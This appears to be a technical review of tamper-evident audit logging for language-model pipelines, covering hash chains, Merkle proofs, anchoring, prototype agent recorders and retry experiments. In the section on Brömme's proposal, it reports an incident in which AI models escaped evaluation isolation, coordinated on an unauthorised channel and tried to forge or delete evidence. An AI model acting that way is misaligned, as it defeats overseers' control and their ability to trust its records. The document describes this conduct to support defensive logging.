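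Forward integrity limits the damage from a stolen key. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this property for audit logs. The program uses a new key for every entry and destroys the old one:

seal_i = HMAC(K_i, H_i), then K_{i+1} = SHA-256(K_i), then erase K_i

The auditor receives a copy of K₁ before the first attempt. The program seals the three attempts with K₁, K₂ and K₃, and afterwards only K₄ remains on the server. An intruder who breaks in then can write convincing records from number 4 onwards, but would have to invert SHA-256 to recover K₂ from K₄. If the intruder edits record 2, the auditor can derive K₂ from K₁ and will find that the record's seal is wrong.

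Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, set out to make entries written before a break-in impossible to modify or destroy undetected. Ma and Tsudik found that an intruder can still delete the newest entries, which are most likely to record the break-in, and an auditor who doesn't know how many entries there should be won't notice. Bellare and Yee's scheme has the same weakness.

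The other gap arises when a person who reads the log on the server recomputes the chain but asks the trusted party to verify only the last seal. An intruder with K₄ can then edit record 2, recompute the chain, add an entry 4 and seal it correctly. The seals on entries 2 and 3 are now wrong, but nobody notices until someone checks every seal.

Ma and Tsudik's design folds each new signature into a single running signature and erases the individual ones. If an intruder removes an entry, the running signature no longer verifies, and the intruder can't subtract the entry's signature because it has been erased. The drawback is that checking one entry means checking the whole log. *waxseal*, an open-source logging library, uses changing keys and compares the length of the log with the position of the current key, which nobody can move backwards.

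All these schemes assume that the log's owner is honest until the break-in. If the insurer secretly keeps K₁, or runs a version of the program that never erases keys, it can reseal the entire log. The schemes also cannot protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder decides what goes into them.

### Signatures

The insurer digitally signs each hash with a private key. Anyone, including the auditor, can check the signatures with the matching public key but cannot use it to forge them. The reader has to get the public key from an independent source, since a forger could sign a false log with their own private key and attach the matching public key.

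The insurer can still rewrite the log and sign the new version. But if the claimant kept the original signed H₃, two contradictory signed versions of entry 3 now exist. The insurer could explain them only by admitting the rewrite or claiming that someone stole its key.

A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that a summary matches the log. CATP issues signed receipts that repeat fields from a log entry, and Zhou created receipts with valid signatures but contradictory contents. The original verifier accepted five of them, including receipts with the wrong decision, tool or timestamp, because it didn't compare those fields with the entry. After Zhou added the comparisons, all 13 test cases gave the expected result. In the insurer's case, a signed certificate could list the main prompt as the source of the $480 while the log listed the fallback prompt.

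### Proving one record among a million

To show that record 2 belongs to a hash chain with a given final hash, the insurer has to supply a hash for every later entry. In a log of 80 million events, such a proof takes 40 million hashes on average, according to Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their alternative needs about 3 kilobytes.

It uses a Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. Suppose the log has grown to eight records, three from the burst-pipe letter and five from other letters:

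```
                  root
              /          \
          h1-4            h5-8
         /    \          /    \
      h1-2    h3-4    h5-6    h7-8
      /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4  h5  h6  h7  h8
```

For an inclusion proof of record 2, the insurer gives the claimant the record and three hashes: h1, h3-4 and h5-8. The claimant:

1. hashes record 2 to get h2;
2. combines h1 and h2 to get h1-2;
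3. combines h1-2 and h3-4 to get h1-4;
4. combines h1-4 and h5-8, and compares the result with the anchored root.

If the insurer had changed the record, the last step would give a different root. The claimant sees no other customer's data.

A proof that a log of eight records contains a particular record needs three hashes, because 8 is 2³. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one record among a million needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

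The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Its specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, adds one byte in front of each record and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these prefixes, someone could present the joined hashes h1 and h2 as a record.

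The specification also defines consistency proofs, which show that a log has changed only by having records added at the end. Suppose the regulator kept h1-4, the root when the log had four records. To prove that the eight-record log extends the old one, the insurer supplies h5-8. The regulator combines it with h1-4 and should get the new root. If the insurer had edited record 2 in the meantime, the hash of the left half of the tree would have changed, and the insurer could not find a value for the right half that combines with h1-4 to give the new root. Proofs for other log sizes can take more hashes, but for a million records they never take more than 21.

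Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets the insurer prove that a search result is complete. The insurer could flag every record that came from the fallback prompt, and each node above would be flagged if any record below it was. Because the hashes cover the flags, an auditor who asks for all flagged records can check that every branch the insurer left out is unflagged. The auditor could then count the other letters that went through the fallback prompt, provided that the program set the flags correctly.

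These proofs help only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log's operator can tamper freely with the entries beneath a particular root if the operator knows that no one will ever audit that root.

### Different logs for different readers

The insurer might keep two versions of the log and show the original to the regulator and the edited one to the claimant. Each version is internally consistent and produces valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues concede that their protocol cannot prevent this by itself and that readers must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* instead calls the log server "essentially untrusted". It argues that an operator who has lied to one reader must maintain the false version for that reader forever, and that a single comparison with another reader's version exposes the lie.

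Both accounts use the same mathematics but differ in their assumptions about how often readers compare what the log has shown them. Browsers and researchers check certificate logs constantly, whereas a claimant and an insurance regulator may never speak. A single published root that everyone checks would serve the insurer's readers better.

The table compares the constructions. Except in the last column, the attacker can rewrite the stored log and recompute ordinary hashes.

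| Construction | Editing, deletion, reordering | Cutting off the end | Different logs for different readers | Works against the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Only if the attacker leaves later hashes unchanged | No | No | No |
| Chain with an outside anchor | Yes, up to the anchor | Yes, up to the anchor | Yes, if all readers check the same anchor | Yes, up to the anchor |
| Keyed chain | Yes, if the attacker lacks the key | No | No | No |
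| Keyed chain that erases old keys | Yes, for entries before the break-in | Not in the original schemes | No | No |
| Signed chain | Yes, if the attacker lacks the private key | No | Only if readers compare signed hashes | Only if a reader kept an earlier signed hash |
| Merkle tree whose readers keep the root | Yes, up to that root | Yes, up to that root | Only if readers compare roots | Yes, up to that root |

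Bindschaedler and colleagues tested some of these cases by attacking a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Their plain chain caught every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last event because each entry in their format carries only the hash of the entry before it, so no hash covers the newest one. Adding a Merkle tree made those changes detectable. Forked logs went undetected until the researchers added an anchor, which caught all of them. The plain chain's detection rates hold only if the attacker does not recompute the later hashes.

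### One record, one sequence of bytes

A hash covers bytes, not meaning. The insurer's program could write the accepted answer in either of these ways:

`{"amount": 480, "cause": "burst pipe"}`

`{"cause":"burst pipe","amount":480.0}`

Most programs treat two records as the same if they differ only in the order of their fields, but the records have different hashes. Moving a log to a database that reorders the fields will therefore make every entry fail verification, even though nobody has tampered with it. To prevent this, logs need a canonical form, a set of rules that gives each record only one sequence of bytes. Brömme recommends the JSON Canonicalization Scheme as an example, and Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format with strict rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers.

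The opposite mistake is to turn different records into the same text before hashing them. Zhou found that CATP's adapter for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, joined the parts of a command with spaces. A command with the single argument "a b" and a command with the two arguments "a" and "b" therefore had the same text and the same hash, although they printed different results, and no later check can recover the difference. The insurer's logger should hash the raw answer for the same reason. If it stripped markdown fences first, record 1 would contain a valid answer with the correct amount of $4,680 and no visible reason for its rejection.

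Record formats also change. If the insurer adds a policy number to its log format next year and the verifier expects that field in every entry, all the old entries will fail verification. According to *waxseal*'s developers, this happened to a production system, which raised a false tampering alarm for every historical row. In their library, each entry carries an identifier calculated from its own list of fields, so the verifier knows which rules to apply. If it doesn't recognise the identifier, it reports the entry as unverifiable rather than altered. The chain contains only a hash of the record's contents, so a company can later delete a claimant's letter without breaking the chain.

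### Unaltered, but not necessarily true or complete

A log with a good anchor proves that a record has not changed since the program committed it. If the record was false then, the chain preserves the falsehood. Suppose a fallback model answered the third attempt, but the logger copied the model's name from the configuration file. The log would contain the wrong model name, and every hash would still verify. Brömme describes deliberate falsification, in which a compromised logging system suppresses the real message and anchors a harmless substitute.

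A chain also cannot show that the log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. Suppose the insurer claims that a person approved every use of the fallback prompt in March. In the first history, the prompt was used twice, both times with approval. The second history adds a third use, which nobody approved and the program never logged. The log is identical in both, so any rule that relies on the log alone must give the same verdict for both. "True" would be wrong in the second history and "false" would be wrong in the first, so the only defensible verdict is "undecidable". Hashes, signatures and anchors don't change this, because they cover only what was logged.

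The claim that every use was approved is easier to refute than to support. One authentic record of an unapproved use is enough to refute it, as long as the list of approvals is complete.

Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the logs that agent software keeps about itself. A hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The experiment is small, but the proof predicts that the hash chain would miss the omissions.

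Showing that the log is complete therefore requires a second record kept by someone else. For the insurer, that could be the model provider's list of requests or the log of a gateway run by a different team. When the auditor compares the two records, a request that appears only in the outside one bypassed the logger, and a request that appears only in the insurer's log may never have happened. The provider's bill is a weaker substitute because it may leave out failed requests. The pipeline should also have its own account. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four, but several senders share the account, so nobody can establish who sent the fourth.

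### Writing the entry before the call

A program that logs only finished attempts leaves no trace of an attempt that crashed halfway. It can avoid this by writing two entries per attempt, one with the prompt and settings before the call and one with the answer or error afterwards. If the log contains the start of attempt 3 but no outcome, a reviewer knows that something is missing and where to look.

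This is most useful for payments. If the connection drops after the bank has paid, as in the earlier case, the log would contain a payment order without a result. Before the program tries again, an employee could ask the bank whether it had paid.

The program has to wait until the first entry is on disk before it makes the call, because a crash would erase an entry still in memory along with the answer. CATP works this way and blocks the action if it cannot write the entry, as Zhou confirmed by making the log file read-only. The *waxseal* library also records an action before it happens, but if logging fails, it lets the work continue and counts the lost entries. Continuing is probably better for draft replies, since a full disk shouldn't halt the office, but for payments the insurer would do better to stop.

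An action may have succeeded even if the log has no outcome for it. In one of Zhou's tests, Codex edited a file on disk as instructed but never reported that it had finished, and the log contained only the first entry.

Writing entries in advance does not capture calls that never reach the logger. An employee with a separate access key could run the burst-pipe letter through ten different prompts, choose the one that returns $480, and install it in the pipeline. The log would then show one prompt and one attempt, both genuine. The insurer can make this harder by giving the only access key to a gateway that logs every request. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest also running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software version it is running. They have not built this, and it would still miss calls made through a personal account.

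## Prototype logging systems for language models

Hashes and anchors protect the insurer's log entries, but the insurer must still decide what each one contains. It could borrow from two working prototypes, a design paper, a proposed internet standard and a set of naming conventions for monitoring software. Only one of the five includes attack tests, and none has a field that marks one attempt as a retry of another.

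### Approvals in the same log

The log that Ojewale and colleagues propose covers a model from the choice of training data through fine-tuning, testing and deployment to incidents in daily use. Both people and programs write entries in it. An approval records that someone authorised a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout. A risk waiver allows a departure from the usual controls within stated limits, and an attestation is a formal statement, such as that the licences are in order. Each entry includes the person responsible, the reason, and the models or deployments it applies to. If the insurer had logged the approval of its fallback prompt this way, the employee who took the claimant's call could have looked up who agreed to ask for a single figure, and why.

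The design has three layers: capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to training scripts, deployment tools and web services record events in a common format. The store layer appends each event to a hash chain. In the use layer, auditors verify the chain, filter it by model or deployment, and export the part they need. Industries can add their own rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment.

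Ojewale and colleagues built part of this as an open-source Python library, whose log is a text file with one JSON record per line. They did not test the log against attacks or measure its speed or size. They call the overhead modest but give no figures, though the claim is plausible for a program that adds a hash and a line of text per event. Without an outside anchor, replaying the library's chain can't confirm that nobody has truncated the log, although they write that it does. They mention such an anchor as an option but did not build one.

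The library's code for live use sits in front of a web service and records a hash of each incoming request and outgoing response, so it misses retries that happen inside the service. If the insurer ran its extraction tool as such a service, the log would show one request and one response for the burst-pipe letter, but not the two rejected answers. To record those, the developers would have to call the logger from inside the retry loop, which the library allows.

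### Agent Flight Recorder

The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues logs the actions of AI agents, programs in which a model runs commands and uses other software. They assume that an attacker takes over the agent's machine and then edits, deletes or reorders entries, or shows different people different versions of the log. The prototype protects only entries written before the takeover, and only if some outside evidence survives, such as an anchor or a copy of the log on another machine.

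Each record describes one action in eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the automatic checks and their verdicts
- any human approval
- what actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and tool results the agent had used
- the version of the code
- any other agent that had asked for the action

In the main configuration, the recorder anchors one hash on a public blockchain after every 100 events.

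In the attack tests described earlier, the complete system caught every attack and raised no false alarms. The tests were single runs on artificial logs, with attacks the designers chose, and did not include cheaper anchors such as a timestamping service. The results match the mathematical predictions, so there is little reason to doubt them.

The overhead measurements are more informative. In this table, the binary record replaces the plain JSON log, and each later row adds a feature to the row above it. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second.

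| Version of the recorder | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20 µs | 31 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured binary record | 6 µs | 10 µs | 476 bytes |
| With hash chain | 48 µs | 77 µs | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle tree | 49 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 bytes |
| With signed anchor | 48 µs | 30 ms | 512 bytes |

A model call often takes a second or more, so 48 microseconds makes no practical difference. The one event in a hundred that completes a batch takes about 30 milliseconds, not counting the time to send the anchor, because the program has to build the tree and sign the anchor. At the fees the researchers assumed, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

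The structured records were also easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search of the plain log for one safety check returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote both searches and planted the failure themselves, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. But an employee who searched the insurer's log for "480" would probably also find policy numbers and telephone numbers containing those digits.

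This format handles rejected answers poorly because each record starts with a proposed action. When the validator rejects a malformed answer, the program has no action to run, so the first two attempts on the burst-pipe letter might leave no record.

### A black box without a prototype

Brömme proposes a similar recorder in a paper that contains no prototype, attack tests, or figures for speed and cost. The proposal responds to a 2026 incident in which AI models got around the isolation controls of an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and reached outside systems. According to the independent investigation Brömme cites, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The investigators also documented attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts.

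Brömme's list of threats includes communication through unauthorised channels, forged records of tool use, and actions that differ from the ones a person approved. Most of these matter less to the insurer, because its model only extracts three fields from a letter and has no access to the log. A payment could still differ from the one a claims handler approved.

Each record contains identifiers for the event, the sender, the recipient and the relevant policy, plus hashes of the message and its context. The messages themselves stay in the company's storage. Brömme sets no fixed anchoring interval. Routine events can be anchored in periodic batches, while approvals, data transfers and other high-impact events may be anchored individually and immediately.

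Brömme also advises against recording low-value events indiscriminately, but a company can't always tell in advance which events will have low value. Attempt 1 on the burst-pipe letter looked like a routine format error, but it contained the only correct amount.

### A one-author draft and an unfinished convention

With a shared log format, auditors could read every company's logs with the same tools. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anybody can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Sharif posted the first version in March, and the IETF's page for that version lists it as an individual submission with no working stream. The August revision expires in February 2027.

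It also competes with other proposals. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) lists several other drafts for signed or chained records, and *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) offers another.

Sharif's record has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent, the session, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. Optional fields identify the model and contain hashes of its input and output. The August revision added a field that shows whether the program wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif requires a record before any payment in high-risk systems.

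The draft's own example shows how unreliable this field can be. One record, supposedly made before a call to a sanctions-screening service, gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which a program could have measured only after the call ended.

Sharif estimates that each signed record adds about 2 milliseconds of overhead and takes up 500 to 2,000 bytes, but says only that the tests used "commodity hardware". The overhead is about 40 times the median for Agent Flight Recorder, mainly because Sharif's program signs every record, while Agent Flight Recorder signs once per batch.

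OpenTelemetry is a widely used open-source project for monitoring software. A span is its record of one operation. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines field names for facts about a model call, including the model requested and the model that answered, the sampling settings, the reason generation ended, the provider's response identifier and the token counts. These fields cover more of an ordinary call than any of the other formats, but none of them records a validator's verdict.

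OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found no official release by late August. In December, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) warned that names could still change. For example, OpenTelemetry's table uses "cache_creation" for tokens written to a cache, while Holloran's code uses "cache_write".

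Support also varies by provider. In May, Greptime (2026) rated the software for OpenAI's models the most mature and noted that community libraries covered Anthropic and others. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that connecting each new framework still takes substantial engineering time, and describes trials in which AI agents do much of this work and engineers review it.

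OpenTelemetry would not be an audit log even if its convention were finished, because a monitoring system may keep only a sample of the spans. A span should also cover a whole call, including automatic retries. Holloran explains that otherwise a rate-limit error followed by a success looks like one fast call. Using a single span is sensible for measuring delays, but it prevents an auditor from seeing the client library's separate attempts. When the validator rejects an answer and the insurer's own code calls the model again, the new call gets its own span, but no attribute marks it as a retry.

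### A record for one attempt

The insurer needs a record for every attempt, valid or not. The example record below combines fields from these formats with others that a retry loop needs. The identifiers, version numbers and model names are fictional, and the four-character codes stand for full hashes.

| Field | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | letter 20417 | letter 20417 | letter 20417 |
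| Attempt | 20417-1 | 20417-2 | 20417-3 |
| Parent attempt | none | 20417-1 | 20417-2 |
| Prompt version | main v12 | main v12 plus error message | fallback v3 |
| Hash of full prompt | 51d0 | 8ac3 | f417 |
| Requested model | large-model | large-model | large-model |
| Served model | large-model-0901 | large-model-0901 | large-model-0901 |
| Sampling settings | defaults, 500-token limit | defaults, 500-token limit | defaults, 500-token limit |
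| Provider's response ID | resp-a1 | resp-b7 | resp-c4 |
| Raw response | date, 4680 and cause in a markdown fence | date and cause | date, 480 and cause |
| Validator version and errors | v7, syntax error at first character | v7, amount missing | v7, none |
| Reason for next step | first failure: resend with error | second failure: use fallback prompt | accepted: stop |
| Final disposition | none | none | saved without human review |

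The log would record the raw responses verbatim, with start and end times. It needs a field for the parent attempt because a pipeline handles many letters at once, so the previous log entry probably belongs to another claimant. It also needs the validator's version so that, once the developers fix the fence problem, a reviewer can see why the program rejected an answer that now passes. The prompt version lets a reviewer find the approval entry for that prompt, if the insurer keeps approvals as Ojewale and colleagues suggest.

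With these records, the insurer could list every letter that went through version 3 of the fallback prompt and reopen the files. It could also search for tasks where the accepted amount differs from an amount in a rejected attempt. That search needs no more model calls, and it would have flagged the burst-pipe letter. It would also flag letters where the retry had corrected a mistake, so a person would still have to read the flagged letters.

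The next table compares this record with the five formats. "No" means that a format has no dedicated field for the information, although a developer could often put it in a general-purpose field.

| Field | Ojewale and colleagues | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Brömme | Sharif | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | No | No | No | Session | Conversation |
| Attempt | Yes | Only if it leads to an action | Yes | Yes | Not for automatic retries |
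| Parent attempt | No | No | No | No | No |
| Prompt version | At deployment | No | No | No | No |
| Full prompt | Hash | Hashes of sources | Hash | Hash | Text, if switched on |
| Requested and served model | One model | No | No | One model | Both |
| Sampling settings | At deployment | No | No | No | Yes |
| Provider's response ID | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Raw response | Hash | Proposed action | Hash | Hash | Text, if switched on |
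| Validator version and errors | Guardrail alerts | Policy version and verdict | Policy ID | Errors | No |
| Reason for next step | No | No | No | Only when a person takes over | No |
| Final disposition | No | No | No | Outcome of each action | No |

The "parent_record_id" field in Sharif's format identifies the preceding record in the session, which may not be the attempt that a retry replaced. OpenTelemetry's conventions describe the model call well, while the other formats cover approvals and policies better. The insurer would have to add its own records of most of the retry loop's decisions.

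### Full text or hashes

Most of these formats keep prompts and answers out of the log by default. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records and tells companies that need them for debugging to use a separate system. OpenTelemetry's software leaves the text out unless a developer chooses to include it. Holloran considers this a good default because prompts contain personal data, can exceed size limits, and often end up with a monitoring vendor whose access controls are looser than the company's own.

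If the insurer kept only the hash of attempt 1's answer, it could prove that the model had answered but not that the answer included $4,680. Under Sharif's rule, the text might survive in the debugging system, but if the developers empty that system every month, the text would be gone by the time the claimant called in the third month.

Hashing also doesn't fully protect privacy, because someone can guess a short, predictable answer and check whether its hash matches. Sharif's claim that nobody can recover the original data from a content hash holds only for text that is hard to guess, such as a long letter. Someone who knows the date of the loss, the cause and the JSON format has only 100,000 whole-dollar amounts below $100,000 to try, and a laptop can hash all of them in about a second. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this guessing. Error messages can also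 reveal private data, since Pydantic's usually quote the value that failed.

Storage space is unlikely to be the obstacle. If the insurer receives 10,000 letters a day, each letter needs 1.33 attempts on average, and each attempt takes up 8 kilobytes including the letter, keeping everything would require about 40 gigabytes a year. The insurer could avoid most of that storage by keeping one copy of each letter and each prompt version and rebuilding the full prompts from them. It could then use the hash in the attempt record to check that a rebuilt prompt matched the one the model had received.

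Controlling who can read the text is harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep it encrypted outside the chain, with a separate key for each event, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand can read only those three. The program derives these keys from a single key for each batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read the whole batch. To erase one letter for good, the insurer has to destroy or replace the batch key, because it could otherwise recreate the letter's key. This still seems the best of the arrangements for the insurer, which needs the text for disputes but has no reason to show an auditor all the letters.

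### When the log cannot be written

If Agent Flight Recorder can't reach the blockchain, the agent keeps running and the recorder keeps logging locally. The only loss is a longer stretch of entries without an anchor. A full disk or a broken logging service is more serious, because the program then has to stop or run without logging.

Of the tools in the previous section, CATP blocks the action and *waxseal* lets it continue. Sharif does not allow silent gaps. If a crash prevents the program from writing a record, it must add one documenting the gap when it resumes. For payments in high-risk systems, Sharif's rule effectively requires the program to stop, because making a payment without a prior record would break the rule.

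A malicious employee can exploit either choice by filling the disk. If the pipeline continues without a log, the employee can make unrecorded changes. If it stops, claims processing halts.

The insurer can stop more easily than many companies because letters can wait. At 10,000 letters spread over a day, a two-hour failure would delay about 830 of them. A customer in a live chat would not wait two hours, so a chat service might reasonably continue without logging. The program can avoid some stoppages by writing records to its own disk while the central log is unavailable and forwarding them later, although a long failure can fill this local buffer too. If the insurer does continue without logging, it should at least mark the affected database records so that staff can process those letters again.

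### Comparing the log with the provider's records

A monitoring program can check the log for missing events, but Brömme notes that it needs an independent source for which events should appear. Sharif suggests keeping two copies of the log, one of them controlled by a compliance team or an outside auditor, and comparing them every hour or day. This finds entries deleted from one copy, but not requests that bypassed the logger, because those are missing from both.

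The model provider's usage records should still contain that request. If they list requests individually, the insurer can match them to its log by response identifier.

The insurer's log and the provider's records can differ for harmless reasons. Suppose the log contains 13,300 attempts for one day and the provider lists 13,420. If the insurer's logger sits outside the client library, the other 120 could be automatic retries, for example when a connection timed out after the provider had finished its answer. They could also be an employee's unlogged experiments. Logging each request inside the library would remove most of this ambiguity.

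If the provider supplies only totals, a missing entry and a fabricated one can cancel out. Comparing token totals as well makes this less likely, but providers count tokens differently. Holloran points out that OpenAI's input count includes tokens read from a cache, while Anthropic's main count leaves them out and lists them separately. For a prompt of 1,500 tokens with 1,200 in the cache, OpenAI reports 1,500 and Anthropic reports 300. An insurer that switched from OpenAI to Anthropic and kept adding up the main count would seem to have lost 80% of its input. Before comparing totals, it has to add the cached tokens back and check that both records use the same time zone to mark the start of each day.

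The provider also has no record of letters that never reached the model. The insurer can find those by comparing the tasks in its log with the mailroom's count. Every letter should have exactly one final disposition. A letter with none probably got stuck partway, and a letter with two may have produced two claims.

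## Controlled experiments on retries, prompts and enforced formats

In 2026, several researchers measured how often informed retries work. Most counted valid outputs, which is easy to automate. Fewer checked whether the outputs were correct, although the insurer needs to know both.

### Nine models with three informed retries

Verma ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step pipeline. The model first listed the people, places and organisations in a question and gave each a short identifier, then wrote down facts about them, and finally answered the question. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several articles, and FinanceBench, which covers company filings. The program made up to three informed retries per step.

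The models made 3,997 attempts. The first answer was valid in 75.7% of steps. Retries fixed 679 of the 704 steps that failed at first, so 948 of the 973 runs (97.4%) finished all three steps. Someone who saw only the finished runs would not know how often the first answer was unusable.

These averages mostly reflect Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025 that produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. The other eight models had a first-pass validity of 90.5%, and only one of their 807 runs failed to finish. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found even fewer format errors when models classified 250 findings from a security review of research artifacts. GPT-5.6 needed no schema repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 needed one and GLM-5.2 needed seven, although Sonnet 5 also had two failures that no repair fixed. The paper warns that these low counts show reliable formatting, not error-free classification.

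In Verma's test, models with similar failure rates failed for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.6% of attempts, mostly by breaking the naming rule for identifiers; Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 15.7%, mostly by exceeding length limits; and GPT-4o failed on 16.0%, mostly by returning a copy of the schema. A developer who knew only the failure rates could not tell which problem to fix.

Some of the rejected answers were reasonable. A GPT-5.6 model gave a street address the identifier "888_7th_avenue", which the validator rejected because identifiers had to start with a letter. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma checked Sonnet 4.6's stored answers against a schema with higher limits, 18 of the 28 failures disappeared. Raising the limits is a fix only if nothing later in the pipeline needs the shorter text. For example, the limit has to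 stay if the insurer's database cuts off the cause of loss at 250 characters.

### Errors hidden behind a code fence

The first answer to the burst-pipe letter failed only because of its markdown fence. Verma later removed such fences from 681 failed answers and validated the answers again. Only 48.0% passed. The other 354 had a second error, nearly always text over a length limit.

The retry message left out the second error, the length, because the parser had stopped at the fence. The model therefore had to use one retry to fix the fence before the program could report the length error. Of the study's 1,101 retry messages, 354 listed only the parse error when the answer also broke the schema.

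This table uses Haiku 4.5 as an example. The first two rows are Verma's figures, and the other two follow from the totals.

| Attempt | Steps that reached it | Valid answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 475 | 240 | 51% |
| 3 | 235 | 91 | 39% |
| 4 | 144 | 120 | 83% |

All 475 first answers had fences, although the prompt forbade them. After one error message, 240 answers were valid and 165 still had fences. From the third attempt onward, no answer had a fence and every failure was a length error.

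Under plain retrying, the success rate tends to fall with each attempt, but here it rose to 83% on the fourth, probably because of the error messages given to the model. Before the third attempt, 165 of the 235 messages mentioned only a syntax error, whereas every message before the fourth mentioned a length limit. This is decent evidence that a model can usually fix an error once it is told about it, though Verma had no comparison group that retried without the message.

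Of the 475 steps, 451 produced a valid answer. The other 24 used up all their retries and ended on a length error. In each case the first answer, once unwrapped, had already exceeded the limit for the same field. In 23 of the 24, the program used two of its three retries on fences, so it told the model about the length limit only once.

If the program had removed the fences before validating, it would have accepted 261 of Haiku's 475 first answers, more than the 240 corrected by the first round of retries, without any extra model calls. For the remaining answers, the first error message would have described the real problem. Verma recommends this change but didn't run the pipeline with it, so nobody knows how many of the 24 it would have saved. The program should also log each fence it removes; otherwise, the developers will think the model has stopped producing them.

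### Three prompts that cannot be ranked

Verma also tried two other prompts on Haiku 4.5. The baseline prompt asked for JSON without code fences. The "aggressive" prompt repeated this in capital letters, with a warning that any response beginning with backticks would be rejected. The other prompt included one correct and one incorrect example.

| Share of attempts | Baseline | Aggressive | With examples |
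|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Length error reported by the validator | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Length error, including those behind fences | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |
| Any failure | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |

The third row shows no increase in long answers, so the examples reduced the fences without making the model wordier. A developer reading only the second row might conclude otherwise, because with fewer fences the validator detected long answers that it had previously missed.

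Verma declines to rank the prompts from the table, for good reasons. The baseline has 1,066 attempts, while the other two prompts have fewer than 200 each. Verma ran those two after the last baseline batch instead of alternating them with the baseline, and used 30 questions for them instead of 50. The differences could therefore come from the questions or the date. The percentages also mix first attempts with retries.

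Even a fair ranking would not show how well these prompts work as fallbacks, because each one handled its questions from the first attempt.

### With or without the error message

Every retry in this pipeline included the error message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of another try. This hardly matters for Haiku's fences, because Haiku ran at a temperature of zero and fenced all 475 first answers, so sending the same prompt again would almost certainly have produced another fence. For a model that passes nine times out of ten, a second try might have worked just as well without the message.

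*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that silent retries worked better than retries that showed the model its error, because models that saw their illegal move often repeated it. The models played search games. In one, the model explores a tree and may ask only about nodes next to those it has already visited. The software enforced the JSON format, so the remaining errors were illegal moves. The program first retried silently, up to 20 times per game, and then showed the model its error for up to five more attempts.

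This remark appears in an appendix, with no supporting figures. The order of the retries also favours the silent ones, because error messages were used only on cases that silent retries had failed to solve.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Yuvraj Verma, 2026; not the Verma cited earlier) compared retry prompts directly. It gave three small Qwen coding models 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries per task. Some retries repeated the original prompt. Others added the failed program and either a bare notice that it was wrong, its test results, or its test results with an instruction to diagnose the mistake first. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

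| Model size (parameters) | No retry | Plain retry | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test results | With diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Plain retrying clearly outperformed the other methods with the smallest model and roughly matched them with the largest. It was also the cheapest method at every size. Adding the test results to the bare notice made no measurable difference. Informed retries produced a gain of 12.2 percentage points for the smallest model, which would look like a great success without the comparison to plain retrying.

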